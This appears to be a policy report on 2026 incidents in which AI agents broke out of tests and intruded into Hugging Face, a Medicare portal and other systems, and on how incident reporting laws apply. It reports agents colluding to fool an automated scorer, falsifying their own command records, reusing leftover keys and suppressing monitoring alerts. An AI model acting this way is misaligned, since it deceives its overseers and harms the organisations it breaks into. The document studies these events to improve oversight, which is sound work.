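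The delay before 11 July was therefore largely due to how staff interpreted the agents' behaviour, which they saw but treated as a fault in a test or a server. On 6 July, a day after discovering the takeover, OpenAI reported the flaw behind it to the company that makes the server's software. Security staff have a long-established practice for reporting software flaws, but none for warning outsiders that agents have started to work together and break out of their test.

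OpenAI writes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the new monitors read the agents' reasoning during tests, while the earlier ones focused mainly on staff using agents to write code. But the alarm of 27 June also reached a person, who let the test continue. OpenAI's other change may therefore matter more. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

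A warning before 11 July might have helped Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used login tokens that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, and one of the first steps towards the July break-in was the discovery of 14 more exposed tokens. OpenAI has no evidence that the two episodes are connected, but a warning in May would have given Hugging Face a reason to search for exposed tokens and cancel them.

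Once the attack had begun, Hugging Face most needed to know where it came from, since OpenAI could have ended it by stopping the test. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but nobody appears to have made the connection until the two companies spoke on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had contained the break-in without OpenAI's help, so the notice mainly helped to explain the attack. One of the people who wrote Hugging Face's post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent had been mapping out what it could do and wasn't trying to break things.

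The week's delay in sharing information harmed OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found access keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the server. If the two companies had shared what they knew on 16 July, OpenAI could have removed the keys.

Other victims found out later or less directly. At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services during the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). It said none of these intrusions was as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

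### An e-mail to Medicare's public inbox

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government messages that a minister released in November.

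OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency had a security centre that worked around the clock, but staff found the e-mail only during a routine review of the inbox almost 36 hours later. They began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening.

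By then the flaw had stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion, and for at least 29 it knew but hadn't told Services Australia, which then took five days to close the portal. If OpenAI had written to the agency on 12 August and the agency had moved at the same pace, the portal would have closed around 17 August.

It is less clear that earlier notice would have left anyone better off. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, and the agency rated the impact as low. Earlier notice would mainly have protected the portal against other intruders, who could have used the same flaw maliciously. Without the e-mail, the flaw might have stayed open indefinitely. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy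 officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light otherwise.

Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his second explanation, that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical counterparts rather than contacting ministers. He told the committee that the company had learned to give notice even when its information was incomplete.

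The first explanation is weak because Services Australia knew its own portal far better than OpenAI did and needed only about two working days to confirm the flaw once it started checking. Waiting for certainty would have been reasonable if checking had been difficult for the agency and a false alarm harmful, but here it kept the question from the people best able to settle it.

The second explanation partly accounts for the delay inside the government. The e-mail described a "security vulnerability", so it entered the queue for vulnerabilities. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned that an AI agent had broken into a government system. They would probably have learned sooner if OpenAI had mentioned the break-in in the subject line or telephoned. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but the agency also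 took six days after finding the message to tell its minister's advisers.

Public disclosure came later still, and both OpenAI and the government had an interest in its timing. On 18 September, the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI was disclosing incidents elsewhere and worried that this one would come out before the government was ready. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches of Australian sites about a week later. The portal was already offline, so secrecy no longer protected it from attack, though officials may have wanted time to finish searching its logs.

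OpenAI says it has since become quicker to give notice. Kwon said the company told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, and credited real-time monitoring. But The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* dates the New South Wales intrusion that OpenAI revealed that week to June. If both describe the same case, OpenAI discovered the intrusion about three months after it happened, and the 48 hours began at discovery.

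### Searching 50 petabytes

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to search old records. On 3 August, Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report that the company and outside experts were searching logs from earlier in the year for more incidents. Reuters could not establish how many they had found. A reader in Canberra could have inferred from the report that there might be other victims, but not that Services Australia was one of them.

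OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records, going back to November 2025. It uses its own models to read them, on around 7,000 dedicated processors, and estimates the cost at more than $500,000 a day. The company is working backwards month by month, looking for signs such as unauthorised changes to websites or the use of other people's passwords. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations.

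The volume of test runs explains some of the delay, and the rarity of intrusions makes the search harder. Suppose that a billion test runs include 100 real intrusions, and that an AI reviewer catches all of them but wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. The reviewer will raise about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a thousand will be real. If each flag takes a person ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. A reviewer that required stronger evidence before flagging a run would raise fewer false alarms but miss more intrusions.

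An agent that strays into a public website also leaves a record much like that of an agent doing its job. The Medicare agent was supposed to collect figures on medical spending, and it did collect some. To recognise the intrusion, a reviewer had to notice how the agent got them, and perhaps also know which figures the Australian government had meant to publish.

None of this explains the second interval. The security team had found evidence of the intrusion by 12 August, but OpenAI took another four weeks to e-mail the victim. The size of the archive is also a poor excuse for not searching it sooner. Monitoring each run as it happened would have taken computing power too, but it would have spread the search over the year and caught an intrusion while the victim could still interrupt it.

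OpenAI now says it prefers to notify an organisation even when it is unclear whether the information its agent reached was meant to be private. Across hundreds of doubtful cases, this policy will lead OpenAI to warn some organisations about information that was never meant to be private. An agency that has received several such warnings may be slow to open the next one. It would help if OpenAI stated in each notice how confident it was and what the recipient should check first.

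### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack while its own investigation was under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers found and the conditions they worked under.

The original plan gave the researchers two days on site at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300, with the agents' complete reasoning included. The researchers also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

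The researchers could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The parties agreed on seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning, and about whether the test had encouraged the attack. The inquiry did not cover the state of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's response.

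METR therefore couldn't check OpenAI's account of the missed alarms, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the arrangement to an aircraft manufacturer limiting the investigation of a crash. Fortune (2026), which quotes him, calls for a regulator with the power to compel evidence. The comparison is less fair to METR, which described the limits on its work at length, but it is fair on the question that matters most to victims, who at OpenAI knew enough to warn them and when.

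Within the limits, METR learned that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters turned off. Many had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way, and agents stuck on such a task tended to look for ways to cheat.

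The agents quickly worked out how to generate answers that would pass. But their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to also check how they had obtained an answer, so hundreds of them cooperated on ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented a check on how answers were obtained.

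A security team could not have guessed this motive from the break-in alone. The motive suggests that an organisation can become a target because it stores material related to an AI test, even if it holds nothing a criminal would want.

Some of the remaining doubts arise because the agents had developed a way to make their own records show a false result for a command. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. METR also estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with some of the rest lost when their environments reset.

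The three researchers also had more material than they could read in six days. Each would have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR saw no sign that the agents doing the reading had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

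OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR states that, except where noted, the report omits nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redaction, which is a weakness of access by invitation.

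METR published its report on 26 August, 44 days after the break-in ended. That was too late to help people respond to the attack, though they could still learn from it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months, and narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. The first report to an affected organisation might need to include only the times, the systems involved and any stolen credentials.

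### Cases that reporters brought out

In early September, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had targeted a German wiki, but only after Reuters had reported it. Fortune (2026) writes that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, which is a narrower denial than the accusation. It did not say when it had learned of the attack. It called the incident similar to others it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models.

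That argument has some merit. Without a standard, one company may publish what another would consider trivial, and look more dangerous as a result. But a company doesn't need a general publication standard to tell the people who run a website that its agents have targeted the site. They could have checked their pages and accounts for changes, and the longer they waited, the more legitimate edits they would have had to sort through.

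Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May, and Google confirmed this in September after journalists asked about it. With an earlier warning, a company that hadn't noticed the intrusion could have closed the way in up to four months sooner, while one that had noticed would mostly have gained an explanation.

The two Anthropic cases involved false information. In July, an Anthropic system gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company detected this in late September, along with 20 incomplete visa applications. Until they were warned, the police had no way of knowing that the tip should be ignored. If detectives followed it up, a warning the same day could have saved them the work and might have spared an innocent person a visit. By late September, a warning could do little more than correct the file. The visa applications were less urgent, since an incomplete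 form already gives an official a reason to stop.

### Incidents still missing from the record

Every known case was brought to light by a developer, a victim, a journalist or, in a case that METR cites, the UK AI Security Institute during its own tests. OpenAI has the most entries in the table, but it has also searched its records extensively and attracted the most reporters. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusion into Australian government systems. This is some evidence, though it rests on the company's word. A developer could also say it had found nothing without ever having looked.

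The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average because the slowest cases have not surfaced yet. Suppose half of all incidents come to light after one month and half after eight. Someone reviewing incidents from the last six months would see only the first kind and conclude that a one-month delay is typical, when the average is four and a half months. More old incidents may therefore surface as OpenAI works back through its records, and the average delay could rise even as the company handles new ones faster.

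Most of the known incidents also did little damage. They show that a victim can remain unaware for months, but they give little idea of how much harm a day's delay would do if an agent had shut down a hospital's computers or a town's water. In such an emergency the victim would notice at once, and the developer might be the last to find out. Hugging Face came closest to this situation. It found the intruder, cut it off and told the public before OpenAI knew the intruder was its own.

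## What reporting rules would have revealed

Hugging Face and Services Australia found out whose agents had entered their systems because OpenAI chose to tell them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report some incidents to a public authority. The Californian and European laws already applied in the summer of 2026, but probably neither required OpenAI to report the two break-ins. None of the four laws requires a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its agent has entered.

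### What the four laws require

The three American laws cover "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three define the term identically. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury; loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

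A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

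| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, a suitable police or safety authority | No individual reports; an anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
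| New York, RAISE Act | Developer reasonably believes one has occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report on AI safety | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | State emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent risk, a suitable police or safety authority | Some reports exempt from disclosure; an anonymised summary from January 2028 | 2027 or 2028 |
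| EU AI Act | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and the new office can write more detailed rules. Legal summaries differ on when the duty to report starts in Illinois. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the whole law as taking effect on 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to put the start of its main duties a year later.

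The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, defines "without undue delay" more precisely. After learning of an incident, a signatory should send a first report within two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The wording of the triggers affects how early a government hears of a problem. A Californian developer that suspects an incident but hasn't confirmed it can argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that in Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

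SB 53 has two gaps that matter for emergency planning. A developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone dies or is injured. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk, so an imminent risk from anything else doesn't trigger it. If the agent at the invented water company had shut the valves and emptied the hydrants but nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would probably have had no duty to report it to California.

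### The two break-ins under state law

Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face attack and the damage was limited, so only the trigger for deception could apply. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet parts of that definition but doubted that it met all of them. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide this. The attack took place during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not deception. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet.

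METR's investigation, published a month later, strengthens the case for deception. Hundreds of agents had worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and some had experimented with falsifying their own records. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that a scorer is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". On catastrophic risk, the attack involved two of the three listed kinds of conduct, a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. It fell short only in the scale of harm, and people can reasonably disagree about how much one small attack reveals about the chance of a billion-dollar one.

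Californian officials have said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. This is a defensible reading of the statute, but Arnold and Llerena observe that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event signals greater danger, without an investigation. It is strange for the law to make reporting depend on the answers to those questions, when a report ought to help officials find them.

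The Medicare case is further from the threshold. The agent retrieved non-public statistics, the Australian agency rated the impact as low, and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, so if it had counted anyway, a report would have been due by 15 August under a 72-hour rule and by 27 August under California's rule. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September.

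An earlier report to California might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 allows officials to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or affected companies. It also requires less information than even a brief warning to a victim would need: only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally.

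SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials might have learned from such a summary that OpenAI was testing agents with some safeguards switched off. But OpenAI's staff had treated the early alarms as faults in a test or a server, so the company might not have reported them.

### The dispute over EU law

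OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the breach, because it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

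There is also a dispute over whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the AI Office's authority. Their argument is strongest for the unreleased model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exemption also seems not to be meant for cases where an agent has left the test and broken into another company, but no court has decided this.

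Officials have confirmed that the EU's AI Office sent requests for information, a narrower step than the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that some outlets have reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she didn't name them. On 14 October she said the requests were about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had found the documents they handed over voluntarily insufficient.

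The Commission has the legal power to request information from a company, and can fine one that ignores the request or gives misleading answers. A request does not mean the Commission has found that the company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can then evaluate the model. The process has the same drawback for victims as the American laws, since the answers go to the AI Office rather than to them.

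### Federal guidance and the White House's demand

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour before it causes concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Existing laws cover some of the consequences. A listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice to people whose personal data a breach exposes. OpenAI was not a listed company at the time, and it found no sign that the Medicare agent had seen personal information.

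In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the group then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report them. A White House demand can put heavy pressure on a company, but it does not create a legal duty by itself. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report when an agent breaks out.

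On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The first section's definitions of a control incident and a near miss come from this document, which uses "super intelligence" where most people write "AI". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of the agencies' examples, including unauthorised control of physical machinery, messages to outsiders and financial transactions.

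This definition covers far more than the state laws, because an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. OpenAI's agents reached the internet against the rules around 26 May and took over an internal server on 5 July. Both events would probably have counted as control incidents. If a rule based on this definition had been in force and OpenAI had obeyed it, a federal agency could have heard about the agents before they attacked Hugging Face.

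According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and with the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate. California may be able to make federal guidance enforceable. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that opts to follow that document then breaks state law if it fails to meet those standards. The office would probably not designate guidance that only invites reports.

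In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga argues that the practices neglect the organisations that agents break into. His company sells protection to such organisations, but the criticism is fair, because the document is mainly for those who train and test agents. The document also leaves out actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. That makes sense for researchers studying why agents misbehave, but a utility operator whose valves are closing needs the same help in the first hour whether or not an attacker told the agent to close them.

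MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans more guidance, possibly including a section on AI malfunctions and misuse in its general incident-response guide.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Almost certainly below it |
| New York and Illinois | Laws not yet in force; same definition as California's | Laws not yet in force; same definition |
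| EU AI Act | OpenAI reported it; lawyers dispute whether it had to | Doubtful, given the low impact and the lack of personal data |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | A control incident, but the practices are voluntary and came later | Probably a control incident, with the same limits |

### How sure a developer should be before giving notice

A developer that must or wants to warn someone still has to decide how much evidence to gather first. On 13 October, Singapore's minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his government and others had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company contacts an organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has identified something. He said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that some governments want a thorough analysis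 first, while others want to hear at once.

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for decisions like this. Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, and that acting prevents a loss of L if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is p, doing nothing costs p·L on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when p·L is greater than C, or

p > C/L.

If the downside of a warning (C) is 1 and the harm it could prevent (L) is 20, warning is worthwhile whenever the probability of that harm is above 5%. A developer that waits until it is 90% sure is acting as though the downside were almost as large as the harm.

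At a probability of exactly 5%, however, 19 warnings in 20 would be false. Each false alarm takes up staff time and makes the recipient less likely to take the next one seriously. If this adds a cost of F whenever the warning proves wrong, acting is worthwhile when

p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F).

With C at 1 and L at 20, a false-alarm cost of 1 raises the threshold for acting to about 10%, and a cost of 10 raises it to about 37%. Acting never requires certainty as long as it costs less than the loss.

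A developer can also investigate before deciding. Say the loss of 20 builds up evenly over 40 days, at 0.5 a day, and an investigation of d days would settle the question. Waiting saves C + F if the alarm is false and costs 0.5·d if it is real. It therefore pays to wait only while

0.5·d·p < (1 − p)(C + F).

With C and F both at 1 and an initial probability of 30%, the developer can justify investigating for about nine days. At 80%, it can justify only one day. The 29-day wait in the Medicare case would make sense only if the probability had started below about 12%, and it was presumably much higher, because OpenAI's security team had already recorded the intrusion. The values for C and F are invented, and the loss from the Medicare flaw may have been small, but warning the agency would also have been little trouble, since it could quickly check the claim itself.

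The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body, warns that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if developers must explain an incident before they have found its cause. The remedy is to require less information at first. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would distract staff from containing an incident, the law could require only a brief notice at first and a full report later. If the notice also gives a probability, recipients can weigh it against the consequences they would face from acting or not acting.

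So far the calculation treats the developer and the victim as one party. In practice, a developer may face most of the legal and reputational cost of a warning while someone else suffers most of the loss. Suppose a warning would cost the developer 3, and it would bear only 2 of the loss of 20. Its threshold is then 3/2, or 150%, so it would not gain by warning anyone even if it were certain of the loss. If legal protection cut the cost of the warning to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 25%. Alternatively, a penalty of 10 for silence, with an even chance that a regulator found out, would add 5 to the cost of staying silent and lower the threshold to 43%.

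SB 53's penalties are probably too low to have much effect of this kind. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can be penalized. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so someone harmed by a late report can't use it to claim damages.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends changes to the American and European rules. The right-hand column of the table applies each recommended change to the events of 2026.

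| Recommendation | Where it could have mattered |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI's staff saw suspicious network scanning on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | METR worked by invitation, within agreed dates and questions |
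| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server but did not make the connection |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Some of the agents' messages disappeared when their environments reset |
| Test legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI waited four weeks to tell Services Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Google's Gemini had entered three companies two months before the Hugging Face attack |

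Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face most directly. An outside organisation that could look up an agent's operator and reach someone on duty there wouldn't have to wait for the developer to search its own logs. Malicious operators wouldn't cooperate, but OpenAI wasn't trying to hide the attack.

The Forum opposes making near misses reportable. It argues that very broad duties would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that voluntary channels are better for early warning signs. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have a stake in the outcome, but the concern about volume is reasonable. California's complaint against OpenAI gives a rough idea of that volume. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during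 testing more than 80 times. Even if all of these fell within one year, an agency would have received fewer than two reports a week from the company. There would be more near misses, so the agency might sensibly accept those in monthly batches.

Other researchers have also looked to older industries for a model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would put frontier AI in the same category as civil nuclear power and aviation, with a legally mandated system for incidents that threaten national security.

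### Candid reports and legal liability

A report is most useful to other developers if it explains which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to make its reports short and vague.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair competition, partly through misleading claims about safety, and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants penalties, court-ordered changes and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Both claims rely on general laws older than SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations. Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier to halt further development, according to the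 trade site Sostav.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint cites as evidence OpenAI's own disclosure, in October, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major developer has found. Executives at other companies may conclude that OpenAI would have been safer if it had searched its records less thoroughly.

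But the state learned of the 80 or more cases from OpenAI, and Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company in October. A law that prevented prosecutors from using anything a company had reported would let a reckless developer protect itself by reporting what it had done. Kolt and colleagues propose liability safe harbours, which protect companies from legal consequences of taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI wants governments to test such protection on a small scale.

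Narrower protection for companies that report seems preferable. The law could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could also reduce penalties for a fault that a company reports promptly, but not if the company knew of an intrusion and didn't tell the victim. Aviation's waiver similarly excludes deliberate violations. With these limits, companies would still have some reason to stay silent, because a report would show plaintiffs where to look.

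### Who may read the reports, and who may speak

California's legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Only officials with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use. The yearly summary will contain anonymised totals, and unless officials change their view, the first edition won't count the Hugging Face attack.

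This secrecy is reasonable while a flaw is unrepaired, but officials must then act on what they learn. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will sit in a state agency that lacks the authority or expertise to use them. They want states to share more with the federal government, which has most of the national security expertise, and with companies exposed to the same weakness. The EU's Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the bloc that have signed suitable agreements. A similar arrangement could have let officials warn Australia. California's emergency office may share reports with "appropriate state agencies", so it could forward one to the drinking water regulator, though it has no duty to do so.

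Employees may be the only other source when a company doesn't report. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

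These protections would have helped few of the people who spoke about the 2026 incidents. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so the unnamed employees who spoke about the German wiki, and the two who linked their dismissal to conversations with evaluators, would have had to rely on other laws. An engineer would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that the company had broken the Act. Someone who knew only that an agent had entered a statistics portal might not have qualified.

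### Sharing within the industry

The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement of March 2025 lets six companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, exchange information without filing a legal report. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from mandatory reporting, because companies would say less if telling a competitor about a problem also obliged them to tell a regulator.

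The Forum says sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements in its first year, but its brief gives no examples an outsider could check. The agreement could have been useful in the spring of 2026. Google's agents entered three companies in May, the same month OpenAI's agents reached the internet against the rules. If either company had described its case to the others, they might have checked whether their own tests were properly sealed. Neither company has said publicly whether it shared its case.

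Hugging Face and Services Australia would not have received such a warning, because neither belongs to the Forum. In May 2026, the Forum said it was exploring how to share information with governments and hoped to admit more AI developers. It did not mention organisations that run AI agents or that might find one in their systems.

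## Preparedness reviews and exercises for governments and emergency services

An incident report is useful to a state emergency office only if someone there understands it and has the power to act on it. Since 2024, researchers and official bodies have tried to judge how well governments could do this. They had no large AI emergency to study, so they used invented scenarios, public documents and expert opinion.

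### Five reviews since 2024

Wasil and colleagues reviewed the US federal government in July 2024, before the American reporting laws existed, so much of their study is now out of date. For each of three threats, they described a plausible scenario, listed ways the government could detect it and respond, and looked for gaps. In one scenario, a company lets a new model take over much of its research, and progress speeds up until nobody can control it. Worried employees don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Many researchers dispute the scenario's assumptions, but the lack of a clear way for employees to report concerns was a real weakness. Two years later, OpenAI employees who knew about the attack on the German wiki talked to journalists.

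MeriTalk's *GAO: DHS Needs to Hone AI Risk Assessment for Critical Infrastructure* describes a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The GAO examined 17 assessments in which nine federal agencies had tried to estimate the risks of AI to infrastructure. None fully measured both how likely each risk was and how much harm it would do. The agencies had been given only 90 days and had trouble finding out where operators were using AI.

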